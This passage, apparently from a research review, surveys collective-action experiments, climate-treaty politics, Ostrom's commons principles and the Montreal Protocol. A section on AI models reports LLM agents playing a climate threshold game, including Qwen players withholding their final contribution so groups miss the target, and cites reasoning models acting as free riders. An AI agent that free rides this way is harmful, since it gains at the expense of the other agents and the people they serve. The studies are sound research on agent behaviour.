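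Suppose the group needs 150 chips to avoid disaster. Each player can buy ten cheap chips and five costly ones for €6. A player who bought none while the others did their part would save €6 but lose €15 in the disaster and €0.75 in benefits from the missing chips. The threat of disaster therefore turns the prisoners' dilemma into a coordination game, in which each player does best by contributing if the others do.

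If the threshold is equally likely to be any number from 100 to 200 chips, each additional chip within that range lowers the chance of disaster by one percentage point. That reduction is worth €0.15 to each player, and adding the usual €0.05 makes the chip worth €0.20. It is worth €2 to the ten players together, so they should buy even the costly chips. If they bought all 200 chips, each would end with €30, compared with €16 if they bought none.

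But a player who considers only their own earnings will not pay €1 for a return of €0.20. Without the costly chips, the group cannot get beyond 100, the bottom of the range, so the cheap chips do not protect anyone either. Each cheap chip then costs a player €0.10 and returns only €0.05, so the players again face a prisoners' dilemma.

Barrett and Dannenberg tested this in 2012 with 400 students, who could propose a group target and pledge their own contributions before they bought any chips. When the students knew the threshold, 18 of 20 groups avoided disaster. When they did not, 16 of 20 groups bought so few chips that disaster was certain. The other four each bought at most 120 chips, which left disaster at least 80% likely. Uncertainty about the size of the loss was much less harmful. This fits the theory, because a player who wants the highest average earnings needs to know only the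 average loss.

### How precise the science would have to be

The same reasoning shows how much uncertainty a group can tolerate. Let *X* be each player's loss in a disaster, *W* the width of the range of possible thresholds, *b* the ordinary benefit of a chip to each player and *c*<sub>B</sub> the price of a costly chip. Within the range, one more chip lowers the chance of disaster by 1/*W*, so a player gains by buying it if

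*X*/*W* + *b* > *c*<sub>B</sub>, or *W* < *X*/(*c*<sub>B</sub> − *b*)

With the game's figures, the critical width is 15/(1 − 0.05), or about 15.8 chips. *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2014) reports a later experiment in which groups faced ranges narrower and wider than this.

| Possible thresholds | Width | What a €1 chip returns to its buyer | Groups that avoided disaster |
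|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | 0 | €15.05 if it is the 150th | 8 of 10 |
| 145–155 | 10 | 15/10 + 0.05 = €1.55 | 4 of 10 |
| 140–160 | 20 | 15/20 + 0.05 = €0.80 | 0 of 10 |
| 135–165 | 30 | 15/30 + 0.05 = €0.55 | 0 of 10 |
| 100–200 | 100 | 15/100 + 0.05 = €0.20 | 0 of 10 |

The first and last rows use the same thresholds as the 2012 experiment and may describe some of the same groups, so it is safest to count only the 30 groups in the three middle rows as new evidence.

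The results from those 30 groups support the theory well. Cooperation collapsed between widths of 10 and 20, as the formula predicts, although the experiment could not show exactly where. At a width of 20, every group failed, even though a costly chip was worth €8 to the group and cost its buyer only €1. At a width of 10, only four groups succeeded, possibly because buying nothing remained an equilibrium and groups still had to coordinate.

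If governments behaved like these students, better science would do little to help them cooperate until it became very precise. Reducing the width of the range from 100 to 20 would leave each player's best choice unchanged. The formula also suggests that groups could tolerate a width of about 33 if the costly chips cost €0.50 instead of €1. A loss of €30 instead of €15 would raise the tolerable width to about 32, so people should find it easier to cooperate against a worse disaster.

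### A warning halfway through

In Barrett and Dannenberg's game, players chose once and the uncertainty never changed. In practice, climate scientists may detect signs of an approaching tipping point after years of delay. *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change* (Hurlstone, White and Newell, 2025) tested whether such a warning would come in time.

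One experiment used Milinski's ten-round game with 240 people at an Australian university. Players started with $40 and lost 90% of their remaining money if their group missed the threshold. Some groups knew the threshold was $120, while the rest knew only that it lay between $0 and $240. In round six, some of the groups that knew only the range unexpectedly learned that it had narrowed.

| What the group knew | Average contribution | Average chance of avoiding disaster | Groups that gave at least $120 |
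|---|---|---|---|
| $120 throughout | $119 | 90% | 9 of 10 |
| $0–240 throughout | $101 | 42% | 3 of 10 |
| $0–240, then $84–156 | $109 | 38% | 4 of 10 |
| $0–240, then $108–132 | $124 | 61% | 7 of 10 |

The less precise warning did not make people less careful. Groups told that the threshold lay between $84 and $156 gave slightly more than groups told it could be anywhere up to $240, but the difference was small enough to be luck. The groups with the narrower range still had a lower chance of avoiding disaster, 38% rather than 42%, because contributions of this size are less likely to reach a threshold in that range. A contribution of $101, for example, gives a 42% chance with the wider range but only a 24% chance with the narrower one.

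The precise warning clearly raised contributions in the second half of the game. The chance of avoiding disaster also rose, from 42% to 61%, but this difference was not statistically significant with ten groups in each version.

Even groups that received the precise warning rarely gave enough to rule out disaster. If each player gives $20, the group reaches $120 and has a 50% chance of disaster. Each player then keeps $20 if there is no disaster and $2 if there is, an average of $11. If each gives $22, the group reaches $132, disaster is impossible and everyone keeps $18. Only two of the ten groups gave that much. Hurlstone and colleagues calculated that players who thought only of their own earnings would stop at a group total of about $125, and the groups gave $124 on average.

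Uncertainty did less harm here than in Barrett and Dannenberg's experiments, where wide ranges for the threshold made failure almost certain. Repeated rounds may have helped, because players could see whether others kept their pledges, but the two games differed in other ways too. Hurlstone and colleagues cite earlier evidence that people contribute more when they fear an uncertain threshold than when they expect only gradual damage.

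### Damage before the disaster

Another hope is that people will cooperate once they start to suffer. *Climate extreme events and climate change are enforced by extortionate freeriders* (Milinski and Innocenti, 2026) tested this with 540 students in Nottingham. Ninety groups played the original game in pounds, with a 90% risk of losing everything. In a third of the groups, each player lost £1 after rounds two, four, six and eight if the group had fallen behind schedule. In another third, the loss rose from £1 to £4, £8 and finally £16.

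A group that meant to reach the target could avoid these losses at no extra cost by paying on time. Yet only 9 of the 30 groups with small losses and 12 of the 30 with rising losses met every deadline. Contributions rose as a deadline approached and then fell back, and groups facing these losses reached the final target about as often as groups without them.

Milinski and Innocenti attribute this to the players who gave less than their fair share of £20. They call these players "extortioners", because the others had to cover the shortfall or risk losing everything. In one group with four such players, the other two gave £40 and £28 and rescued everyone. Groups with more low contributors were more likely to fail.

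The Max Planck Society's *‘Extortionate’ free riders undermine climate protection* (2026), which announced the study in January, puts the share of such players at around 40% in this and other experiments. The study's own counts are 65, 65 and 60 in the three versions, a total of 190 out of 540, or 35%. The 40% figure comes from earlier experiments.

The word "extortioner" also implies a deliberate strategy, which a player's total doesn't establish. Milinski and Innocenti sorted players by their totals after the game, so a player who gave £18 out of caution or confusion counts as an extortioner. First-round choices did predict players' totals, with correlations between 0.53 and 0.61, but many players could still have changed course.

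The announcement also says that these people cannot be disciplined, but the experiment did not test this. The losses fell equally on generous and selfish members of a group, and players could not punish each other. Martin and colleagues note that people in economic games are more willing to cooperate when they can hold others to account by punishing them.

### From students to governments

Students playing for €40 are not much like governments negotiating over their energy supplies. Martin and colleagues found that 92 of the studies they reviewed used only students, while 21 used people such as climate policymakers or residents of affected communities. They identified several other gaps between the games and real climate policy:

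- In 148 of the studies, players began with no existing level of cooperation, whereas governments begin with decades of emissions and broken promises.
- Players usually help by giving money. In real life, people often have to give up something that causes emissions, such as a flight, and one experiment found tentative evidence that groups do worse when players can also take from the common fund.
- Players know what their choices do to everyone's earnings, while many people do not know which of their habits cause the most emissions.
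- Most disasters in these games happen at one moment to everyone, whereas climate damage builds up over decades and hurts some countries far more than others.

Two of the studies in the review compared people's choices in a game with their willingness to pay for real carbon credits, and found that the game choices may be a poor guide to that willingness. A 90% success rate in Magdeburg therefore doesn't show that governments would almost certainly cooperate if they knew the threshold. A student can keep a pledge by clicking a button, but a president has to get it through a legislature and may lose the votes of the people who bear the cost.

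Comparisons between versions of a game are more informative. Barrett and Dannenberg's students all faced the same prices and average loss, and differed only in the information they had. The results are strong evidence that uncertainty about a threshold can by itself destroy cooperation, even among ten people who can exchange pledges and face no lobbying. Martin and colleagues also think threshold games fit treaty negotiations fairly well, and better than they fit everyday choices about food or travel.

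Governments have some advantages that the students lacked. They can bargain for years, pay one another, and penalise countries that stay out of an agreement, as the Montreal Protocol did with trade restrictions. An experiment without these tools can't show that they would fail.

### A race between two players

Milinski's game offers no prize for beating the other players. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) ran an experiment closer to the race models in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*. They recruited participants online, paired them and asked each to run a company developing a technology. Their analysis covers 338 people.

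In each round, both players chose safe or unsafe development for their companies. Safe development moved a company forward one step, and unsafe development moved it one and a half. Unsafe development also paid more immediately, whatever the rival did. From the fifth round on, the race had a 20% chance of ending after each round, so it lasted nine rounds on average. The company in front at the end won 100 units, or each won 50 if they were tied.

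A company that won or tied could suffer a setback and lose everything it had earned. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which the company had chosen unsafe development, multiplied by 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the version of the game.

Fernández Domingos and Han preregistered a prediction that people would behave more safely with a maximum of 90% than with 60%, but found no significant difference. People's general attitudes to risk, measured in a separate task, did not predict their choices either.

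The rules may explain part of this. Suppose both players choose safe development for nine rounds. They tie, and each earns 9 + 50 = 59. If one of them instead makes a single unsafe choice, that player wins outright and earns 110.4 unless a setback occurs. Even in the most dangerous version, the chance of a setback is only 10%, so the player's average earnings would be about 99. A high maximum risk greatly reduces the expected earnings from constant recklessness, but a player can still gain by being slightly more reckless than a rival.

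The clearest other pattern was that players tended to copy their rivals. After a rival chose unsafe development, the odds that a player would do the same were roughly 1.8 to 1.9 times as high. Players who chose unsafe development in the first round were also more likely to choose it later.

The evidence for the claim in the title, that falling behind drives unsafe development, is weaker. When both players had just chosen safe development, the one who was behind was more likely to switch to unsafe, but this effect was barely statistically significant in one version of the analysis and not significant in another. When a player had just chosen unsafe development and the rival had not, the estimated effect was slightly in the opposite direction.

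Fernández Domingos and Han acknowledge that they found these patterns after their original predictions failed, and that the patterns do not establish cause and effect. Every participant had a rival, so the experiment cannot show how much safer people would have been without one.

The setbacks harmed only the company that had them. The experiment therefore tests rivalry over a prize, without the externality that makes an AI disaster harmful to everyone. It also leaves out the regulation and concern for reputation that can restrain a real company.

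### AI models in the same games

Companies increasingly use AI agents, systems that carry out tasks for a user, and these agents may soon negotiate or share resources with one another. Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026) warn in *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* that agents can each serve their own user competently and still produce poor results for everyone.

In *Cooperation Without Adaptation*, Huynh, Pham and colleagues (2026) had five AI models play Milinski's game 3,950 times. In the basic version, six copies of the same model played together at 11 levels of risk, from 0% to 100%. A group that responded perfectly would give nothing when the risk was below 50% and exactly 120 units when it was above 50%.

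| Model | Average contribution per player at zero risk | Groups that reached the target, all risk levels | Share of possible earnings lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 20.9 | 98% | 26% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 20.0 | 100% | 21% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.0 | 70% | 25% |
| Qwen3-235B | 18.0 | 2% | 57% |
| Grok 4.20 | 37.4 | 100% | 80% |

All the models except Grok gave about 20 units each at every risk above zero, whereas human players had responded strongly to changes in risk. Four of the five models also contributed when the risk was zero, which lowered their own earnings and helped nobody. Grok's players kept contributing after their group had reached the target. Qwen's players gave two units a round for nine rounds, but nearly all of them gave nothing in the last round, so their groups just missed the target.

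Some of this depended on the instructions. When Huynh and colleagues told the models that only their own final payment mattered, Claude and Gemini gave almost nothing at zero risk. But they still gave a full share at a risk of 10%, even though giving nothing would have earned more on average. Claude, Gemini and GPT could mostly identify which choice paid better at a given risk, yet they contributed almost the same amount at low and high risk.

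A high success rate among copies of one model may not carry over to groups that include a different model. Groups of six Gemini players always reached the target. When a Qwen player took the place of one Gemini player, only 11 of 30 groups reached it, because the Gemini players gave exactly their share and left nothing to cover a shortfall in the last round. Groups of Claude players, who gave slightly more than they needed to, did better when a Qwen player joined.

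Huynh and colleagues chose models that a company might plausibly run in large numbers, not their makers' most capable systems. More capable models will not necessarily cooperate better. Huynh and colleagues cite one study in which models that reason at length before answering were free riders, and another in which groups of agents overused a common resource, as Hardin's herdsmen did.

In a further simulation, users replaced agents that earned little with copies of agents that earned more. Within any one group, the player who gives least earns most, even if giving so little makes the whole group more likely to fail. When the whole population was a single group of six agents, this process therefore favoured Qwen. At a risk of 90%, the models it selected reached the target 47% of the time, compared with 76% for models picked at random.

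With 30 agents in randomly mixed groups, the same process favoured Gemini at medium and high risk. In this setup, agents in failing groups competed with agents from successful ones, so an agent could benefit from helping its group succeed. Seven or eight agents were enough to shift the advantage to Gemini.

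## Field tests of the free-riding explanation

In a laboratory game, free riding earns a player more because the experimenter has set the payoffs that way. Villages and governments have many other reasons for what they do, so researchers have looked for free riding in their actual behaviour. The evidence from villages is older and clearer than the evidence from governments, whose motives are still disputed.

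### Pastures and fisheries

*Governing the Commons* (1990), Elinor Ostrom's answer to Hardin, rests on case studies by anthropologists and other fieldworkers who had spent long periods in one place. They had written for different purposes, so Ostrom recorded the same information from each study: who could use the resource, who made the rules, who checked on the users, and what happened to those who cheated. She compared groups that had managed a resource for at least a century with groups whose arrangements had failed or looked fragile.

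The anthropologist Robert Netting studied Törbel, a Swiss mountain village whose people share a summer pasture much like the one Hardin imagined. The villagers signed an agreement on the pasture's use in 1483. A 1517 rule forbade anyone to send more cows up the mountain than they could feed through the winter. Winter hay came mostly from a family's own meadows, so free summer grass gave nobody a reason to buy another cow. Outsiders who bought land in the village got no right to the pasture. A local official fined people who sent too many animals, and he had an incentive to enforce the limit because he kept half of each fine.

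Mawelle, a fishing village in Sri Lanka, did worse. Crews there hauled large nets from the beach, and a rotation gave every net a fair turn at the best times and places but didn't limit the number of nets. When fish became more valuable, families kept adding nets long after an extra one had stopped increasing the total catch. A new net took turns away from the others, so its owner gained at the neighbours' expense, like the herdsman with one more cow. There was an official limit on nets, but the villagers could not get it enforced.

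From such comparisons Ostrom drew eight design principles that the lasting arrangements tended to share:

- It is clear who may use the resource and where it ends.
- The rules suit local conditions, and what users take is in proportion to what they contribute.
- Most of the people whom the rules bind can take part in changing them.
- The monitors are users themselves or answer to the users.
- Penalties start small and grow with repeated or serious offences.
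- Users have a cheap, local way to settle disputes.
- The government lets them make their own rules.
- In large systems, small groups handle local matters within bigger ones.

Later research mostly supports these principles. Cox, Arnold and Villamayor-Tomás reviewed 91 studies in 2010 and found good support for them. In 2016 Baggio and colleagues examined 69 irrigation systems, fisheries and forests to see which combinations of principles were associated with success. Rules that suited local conditions mattered everywhere. Clear membership mattered more for mobile resources, such as fish, and monitoring mattered more for stationary ones.

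It is harder to say whether the principles predict success. Researchers usually coded the rules and the outcome from the same case study, when they already knew the outcome. A thriving community may also find it easier to keep good rules. Slough, Rubenson and colleagues (2021) avoided these problems by coordinating trials in six countries that randomly chose which communities received help to monitor a forest or water source. On average, monitoring modestly reduced overuse. This is good evidence for one principle, but little evidence about the other seven.

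Governments lack much of what made Törbel work. The village could keep outsiders off its pasture, but no one can keep a country from using the atmosphere. Villagers met constantly and expected their grandchildren to go on sharing the land. Their rules bound even the people who voted against them, whereas a treaty binds only the countries that accept it. Ostrom and four colleagues listed several such obstacles in *Science* in 1999, including the large number and diversity of users, the speed of change and the lack of a second planet to experiment on. Still, in a 2009 paper for the World Bank, Ostrom argued that cities, companies and national governments should act without waiting for a global treaty, partly because many emission cuts also have local benefits.

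### The case against free riding

In *Prisoners of the Wrong Dilemma*, Aklin and Mildenberger (2020) used emissions and policy data, archives, and interviews with officials to challenge the usual view of climate politics. They thought the evidence for free riding was weak given how widely scholars assumed it. As an alternative, they proposed distributive conflict, a struggle within a country between those who would gain from a policy and those who would lose.

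Suppose that closing a country's coal mines would cost 10,000 miners $50,000 each and save 50 million other residents $30 each in medical bills and flood damage. The country as a whole would gain $1.5 billion and lose $0.5 billion, so it should close the mines even if no other country did anything. But each miner has a strong reason to fight the plan, and hardly anyone will go to a meeting for $30. If the government gives in to the miners, free riding among countries has nothing to do with it. (Free riding among the 50 million does. Olson's theory explains the weakness of large groups within a country as well as it explains the weakness of treaties.)

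Aklin and Mildenberger derived three strong predictions from the free-riding account and looked for evidence of each.

If the free-riding explanation is right, governments should not adopt costly climate policies until an international institution restrains free riders. Yet Finland introduced a carbon tax in 1990, and Norway and Sweden followed in 1991. All three acted before governments adopted the United Nations (UN) climate convention in 1992, and even that convention contains no binding national limits.

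Aklin and Mildenberger found that governments adopted climate policies largely regardless of what other countries did. Under the free-riding explanation, countries should do more when others do more.

If the free-riding explanation is right, other countries should defect when a major one does. The best test is the American exit from the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 treaty that set emission limits for rich countries. The United States, then the largest emitter, had signed the treaty, but President George W. Bush rejected it in March 2001. Although this gave the other parties a good excuse to give up, the European Union and Japan ratified the treaty in 2002. It took effect in February 2005, a few weeks after the EU opened its own market in emission permits.

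Australia's conservative government also refused to ratify, citing the American decision. But Australia ratified in December 2007, days after a Labor government took office and while the United States was still outside the treaty, so the timing is explained by the change of government rather than by American policy. Canada is better evidence for the free-riding explanation. It ratified in 2002 and announced its withdrawal in 2011, complaining that the treaty covered neither the United States nor China. But there too, the government had changed, and the Liberals who ratified had been replaced by Conservatives with strong support in the oil-producing west.

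Aklin and Mildenberger also considered weaker claims, under which free riding limits how much governments do but doesn't stop them from acting. These claims are harder to refute, because a timid carbon tax looks the same whether a government is holding back because other countries are or because its steel industry has complained. They concluded that distributive conflict alone could explain the record at least as well.

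### What happens when one country stops cutting

In *Comment*, a reply in the journal that had published the original article, Kennard and Schnakenberg (2023) objected that the tests could not settle whether the free-riding explanation is correct. They pointed out that standard models of collective action imply neither that countries reciprocate nor that they do nothing without a treaty.

In a simple example, three identical countries can cut emissions, and a country's first unit costs it 1, its second costs 2, and so on. If every unit cut anywhere is worth 3 to each country, each cuts three units out of self-interest, even without a treaty. If one country stops, another unit is still worth 3 to each of the others, so they each keep cutting three units.

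Suppose instead that further cuts become less valuable as the total grows, because the first ones avert the worst damage. Let the next unit be worth 12 minus the total already cut. The three countries again cut three units each, since the next unit is worth 3 when the total is nine. If one country stops, further cuts become more valuable to the other two, which raise theirs to four units each, so the total falls only from nine to eight.

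Reciprocity appears when countries have already agreed to cooperate. If the three have a treaty and each unit cut is worth 3 to each of them, a member counts the benefit to all three, which is 9, and cuts nine units. If one leaves, the response of the other two depends on what had kept the three in the treaty.

| Version of the model | Each remaining country's cut before one country stops or leaves | Afterwards |
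|---|---|---|
| No treaty, every unit equally valuable | 3 | 3 |
| No treaty, further units less valuable | 3 | 4 |
| Treaty, and the other two stay in it | 9 | 6 |
| Treaty that ends if anyone leaves | 9 | 3 |

All four rows describe countries that pursue only their own interest. Europe's reaction to the American exit from Kyoto contradicts the last row and is hard to reconcile with the third, but it fits the first two reasonably well. It also fits distributive conflict, because a government that answers to its own industries and voters has little reason to change course when Washington does. Political scientists call two such theories observationally equivalent because they predict the same events, so we cannot use those events to determine which is right.

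Aklin and Mildenberger (2023) replied in *The Persistent Absence of Empirical Evidence for Free-Riding in Global Climate Politics*. Both sides have a point. Kennard and Schnakenberg are right that Kyoto does not refute free riding in general. But their theory allows other countries to do more, less or the same, so what those countries did does not support it either. Kyoto does count against a version of the theory common in speeches, in which governments would gladly act and are only waiting for others.

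### Do large countries do more?

A better test would use a prediction that follows from most versions of the free-riding explanation but not from distributive conflict. Schmidt, Drupp and colleagues (2022) proposed one based on population in *Testing the free-rider hypothesis in climate policy*. By Nordhaus's reasoning, a self-interested country's carbon price depends on its share of the world's climate damage. If countries are otherwise alike, their carbon prices should therefore be proportional to their populations.

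A country of population *P* should set a price of *P* × *b*′(*A*), where *b*′(*A*) is what one more unit of worldwide cuts is worth to each person. Since *b*′(*A*) is the same everywhere, the ratio of two countries' prices equals the ratio of their populations, whatever the shape of the benefit and cost curves. A government that cared equally about everyone in the world would use the world's population in place of its own, so its country's size would not affect its price.

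If countries set carbon prices purely out of self-interest, the United States should have a price about 33 times Sweden's, because it has about 33 times as many people. In 2020 the average price, counting untaxed emissions as zero, was $0.73 a tonne in the United States and $67.40 in Sweden. If a tonne of carbon dioxide did $100 of harm spread evenly over the world's people, a purely self-interested price would have been about $4 in the United States and 13 cents in Sweden. Sweden was doing far more than a free rider would, and the United States, by this measure, was doing less.

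Schmidt and colleagues found no sign of the predicted pattern among 195 countries. A country with one more percentage point of the world's population had a carbon price about 22 cents *lower*, a difference that could easily be chance. The conclusion held when they dropped China and India, and when they looked only at Europe. They also found no sign of the pattern among the 40 countries that had a carbon price, after allowing for income, emissions, the quality of government, dependence on fossil fuels and expected climate damage.

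The test has weaknesses. Carbon prices are only part of climate policy, and the United States has relied more on subsidies and regulation. Many European countries share one permit market, so their prices are not separate national decisions. The result also does not rule out free riding, since differences in domestic politics may be large enough to hide a modest effect of country size. But it is strong evidence against the idea that free riding explains *which* countries do more.

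Experts who work on the problem seem to agree. Schmidt and colleagues cite a survey by Kornek and colleagues (2020) of people involved in the UN negotiations and the UN's scientific climate panel. Respondents rated opposition from special interests, such as high-emission industries, as the most important obstacle overall. Free riding received fewer high ratings than most other obstacles on the list.

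### Countries that learn from one another

Countries tend to move in the same direction on climate policy, although the simplest explanation based on distributive conflict leaves little room for foreign influence. Melnick (2025), in *Learning and Free-Riding in International Climate Policymaking*, suggests that countries learn from each other whether green policies are worthwhile.

In his model, one country acts and another watches. The leader's effort leaves the follower less to do, which tempts it to free ride. But the leader would be unlikely to do so much unless it expected good returns, so its effort also makes the follower more optimistic about the returns.

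Suppose the follower values a total effort of *A* at *θ*√*A*, where *θ* is what it expects from the green transition, and pays 0.25 for each unit of its own effort. Its best choice is to bring the total up to 4*θ*². If *θ* is 1 and the leader supplies one unit, the follower adds three. If the leader supplies three units and the follower learns nothing from this, it adds only one. But if the leader's example raises *θ* to 1.25, the follower wants a total of 6.25 and adds 3.25, slightly more than when the leader supplied one unit. If *θ* rises only to 1.1, the follower adds 1.84. Free riding and learning both affect the follower in these last two cases, and whether its effort rises or falls depends on which effect is stronger.

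Melnick's data cover climate laws in 199 countries and the European Union from 1990 to 2024. Countries tended to pass more laws after years in which other countries had passed more. The same pattern appeared in indices of how strict environmental policy is, which cover 40 to 50 mostly richer countries. Falling solar panel prices or a series of bad summers could also produce this pattern by prompting many governments to act at once. Melnick accounted for each country's own trend over time but still presents the results only as correlations.

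He therefore looked for sudden changes in what the world expected of one large emitter, and chose the American elections of 2016 and 2020. If countries make up for each other's inaction, they should have passed more climate laws after Donald Trump's victory and fewer after Joe Biden's. The rate hardly changed after Trump won, but after Biden won, the chance that a country adopted a climate law in a given month rose by about 7 percentage points, compared with an average of 12%. Biden's victory may explain only part of that rise, because the 2020 estimate uses up to four years of data on either side of the vote, a period that includes the pandemic and a major climate summit. Both results count against the second row of the table above. The first row, in which free riders ignore one another, implies no change after either election, which fits 2016 better than 2020.

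Rowan (2025), in *From Gridlock to Ratchet*, compared the national targets that governments submitted before the Paris climate conference in 2015 with their updates for Glasgow in 2021. Of the 112 countries he could compare, 73 strengthened their targets, 9 kept them and 30 weakened them. When a country's trading partners had set targets one percentage point stronger, its own new target was about one point stronger, after allowing for its old one. This is the opposite of what we would expect if countries competed by keeping their industries free of climate rules, because they would then weaken their targets when their trading partners' targets were strong.

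Trading partners often belong to the same international organisations, and when Rowan included both kinds of tie, shared memberships seemed to matter more than trade. He argues that governments that deal with each other constantly can trust each other's promises, a little like the villagers of Törbel. The evidence is suggestive at best, because the results were no longer statistically significant when he allowed for differences between regions, and because a government can set a target without meeting it.

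*Does the World Free Ride on US Pledges* uses a simpler measure. It divides the cuts that other countries have pledged by those the United States has pledged, and gets ratios from 2.5 to 10.8. Other countries have therefore promised substantial cuts, but not necessarily because of the United States, since the ratio would be just as high if every government had made the same pledge without knowing about the others.

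Public opinion may be one channel of influence. *They Reduce, We Reduce* surveyed 4,000 people in China, India, Japan and the United States and found that those who thought other countries were making an effort were more willing to support climate policy at home. But people who like climate policy may also think better of foreigners who adopt it, so experiments are more useful here. *Conditionality and the Politics of Climate Change* (Aklin, Buntaine and Mildenberger, 2023) reports three experiments in ten large emitting countries. Unconditional foreign pledges raised support, but promises to act if others did, which a government would use to bargain its way out of a prisoners' dilemma, did not.

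A new test on the scale of Kyoto is under way. President Trump ordered the United States out of the Paris Agreement in January 2025. A year later, according to a policy brief from the Norwegian Institute of International Affairs (NUPI, 2026), he announced that the country would leave the UN climate convention as well. It would be the only UN member outside the convention unless others followed, according to Resources' *America's Great Global Governance Withdrawal Risks Global Climate Action*. Membership is a poor guide to the test's result because a government can stay in a treaty and quietly do less. It will take years of laws and budgets to find out whether any have.

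### Where the two explanations meet

The free-riding and distributive-conflict explanations can both be true. Melnick and Smith (2025), in *Shaming Paris*, model a country in which a Green and a Brown party compete for office. Every unit of emissions cut anywhere is worth the same to everyone, so no country's best choice depends on what the others do, as in the first row of the table. Each party also ignores the benefit to foreigners, which is free riding in the ordinary sense. Yet all the differences between countries come from domestic politics. A Green government may set a demanding target to constrain its successor. A Brown government that cares mainly about winning may set one too, because voters know that the Greens would carry it out at some expense while the Browns would let it lapse.

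In a model like this, free riding makes every country's effort too low, and domestic politics determines how low. Most of the field evidence concerns differences between countries or changes over time, so it bears on the role of domestic politics. It is much weaker evidence about free riding, because no one has observed a world in which governments gave losses abroad the same weight as losses at home.

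*Catalytic cooperation* (Hale 2018) also rejects the tragedy of the commons as an explanation of climate politics. Countries differ in how much they want to act, many emissions cuts bring local benefits such as cleaner air, and early action can make later action cheaper. A few willing countries can therefore start before the rest agree. For example, German and Chinese support for solar power, whatever its motives, lowered the price of panels for everyone.

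### What this means for the comparison with climate change

These researchers disagree about why governments have done so little to cut emissions, though none disputes that emissions are an externality. Each explanation suggests a different remedy. If free riding is the main obstacle, Nordhaus's trade penalties make sense. If governments mainly fear that their factories will lose business to countries with weaker rules, a charge on imports could even out the costs, as Schmidt and colleagues suggest. In *Existential Politics*, Green sees a struggle between owners of fossil fuel assets, who stand to lose trillions, and the weaker owners of green assets. She would use international rules on tax, finance and trade to constrain the first group and enlarge the second.

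People who cite climate change as the model of a structural risk may mean either the harm or the politics. The harm fits the definition well. The usual account of the politics, in which every government would act if the others did, is much less secure. Sweden acted without waiting for others, and Australia changed its policy after an election. Conflict within a country over who gains and who loses from climate policy is still structural, because if one coal company stopped lobbying, many others would have the same reason to continue. But the incentives that matter may then be domestic, and a new treaty would not change them. Similarly, an AI company that blames its rivals for its haste may be under pressure from its own investors instead.

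## What climate treaties and carbon prices achieved

Governments have tried most of the remedies that economists propose for shared harms, some of them for decades. Comparing emissions before and after a policy is a poor way to judge its effect, because recessions, mild winters and cheap gas also change emissions. Researchers therefore estimate what would have happened without the policy (the counterfactual), and they often disagree because they estimate it differently.

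### The ozone treaty

Manufacturers once used chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) in refrigerators, spray cans and foam. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that these gases release chlorine high in the atmosphere, where it destroys the ozone that blocks ultraviolet light. British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica in 1985. Two years later 24 countries and the European Community signed the Montreal Protocol, which at first only required rich countries to halve their use of CFCs. Later amendments required rich countries to stop producing CFCs by 1996 and poorer countries to stop by 2010, with small exemptions.

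Every member of the United Nations has joined the Montreal Protocol, and together they have eliminated about 99% of the ozone-depleting substances it controls. In their 2022 assessment, the treaty's scientific advisers expected ozone to return to its 1980 level by about 2040 over most of the world, 2045 over the Arctic and 2066 over the Antarctic.

In *What Would Have Happened to the Ozone Layer If Chlorofluorocarbons Had Not Been Regulated?*, Newman and colleagues (2009) simulated a world in which production of ozone-depleting gases grew by 3% a year, and found that two-thirds of the world's ozone would have disappeared by 2065. The chemistry is sound, but it is hard to believe that governments would have done nothing for 80 years while skin cancer rates soared. The simulation shows the benefit of ending CFC use, but not how much of that benefit came from the treaty, because countries might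 have banned CFCs later without it.

### Why countries joined

The treaty penalised countries that stayed out. From 1990 members could not import CFCs from non-members, and from 1993 they could not export CFCs to them. Members also stopped importing products that contained CFCs, such as refrigerators. They considered banning goods made with CFCs but not containing them, such as circuit boards, but customs officers had no practical way to identify these goods. As more countries joined, outsiders had fewer places to buy CFCs or sell their refrigerators.

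Poorer countries also received money and ten extra years to comply. China and India, which expected hundreds of millions of households to buy their first refrigerators, did not sign in 1987. In 1990 rich members created the Multilateral Fund to pay poorer members' extra costs of switching to other chemicals. They promised $160 million for the first three years, and another $80 million if China and India joined. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992.

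The industry was small, too. Fewer than two dozen companies made most of the world's CFCs, and the American company DuPont made about a quarter. Governments could identify the producers and check what they made. By contrast, carbon dioxide comes from billions of engines, boilers and furnaces.

Scholars disagree about which of these features mattered most, or whether the treaty mattered much at all. One sceptical view is that the main countries would have acted anyway out of self-interest. Sunstein (2007), in *Of Montreal and Kyoto*, reports American government estimates from the time that the treaty would cost the United States $21 billion and bring it about $3.6 trillion in benefits, mostly by preventing deaths from skin cancer. By the same estimates, the United States would still have gained nearly $1.4 trillion at the same cost if no other country had joined. This put it in a similar position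 to the large country in the ten-country example, which cuts on its own.

Murdoch and Sandler (1997) found evidence for this in *The Voluntary Provision of a Pure Public Good*. Between 1986 and 1989, before the treaty's limits took effect, many countries cut their CFC emissions by more than its original text required. The cuts varied across countries as the researchers would expect if governments were acting separately. But the first cuts were the easy ones, such as replacing the gas in spray cans. The data end before the complete phase-out and before most poor countries had to do anything, so self-interest may explain the early cuts better than the phase-out.

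A second explanation is that limits on CFCs came to suit DuPont and its competitors. CFCs were old chemicals that earned thin profits. Companies could patent the replacements and charge more for them, provided that nobody could undercut them with CFCs. DuPont had long opposed regulation, but it accepted international limits in 1986 and announced in 1988 that it would stop making CFCs. This fits the distributive-conflict view of politics, since the companies with the most to lose from regulation could now profit from it.

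Ready substitutes explain the Montreal Protocol's success at most in part. Industry knew of some candidates to replace CFCs before the treaty was signed in 1987, but much of the research came afterward. Dugoua's *Induced Innovation and International Environmental Agreements* compared patents and scientific articles on CFC substitutes with those on other hazardous chemicals that the treaty did not cover. Work on the substitutes rose sharply after 1987 relative to the other group.

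*Estimating Strategic Models of International Treaty Formation* (Wagner 2016) studied ratification dates and found that ratification by some countries made others more willing to ratify. If countries had been free riding, it would have made them less willing. The trade restrictions could explain this pattern, but so could fear of being left with an obsolete industry. No statistical method can cleanly separate the effects of the penalties, the fund and the substitutes, because they all arrived within a few years and applied almost everywhere. The dates on which China and India joined are fairly good evidence that the fund mattered to them.

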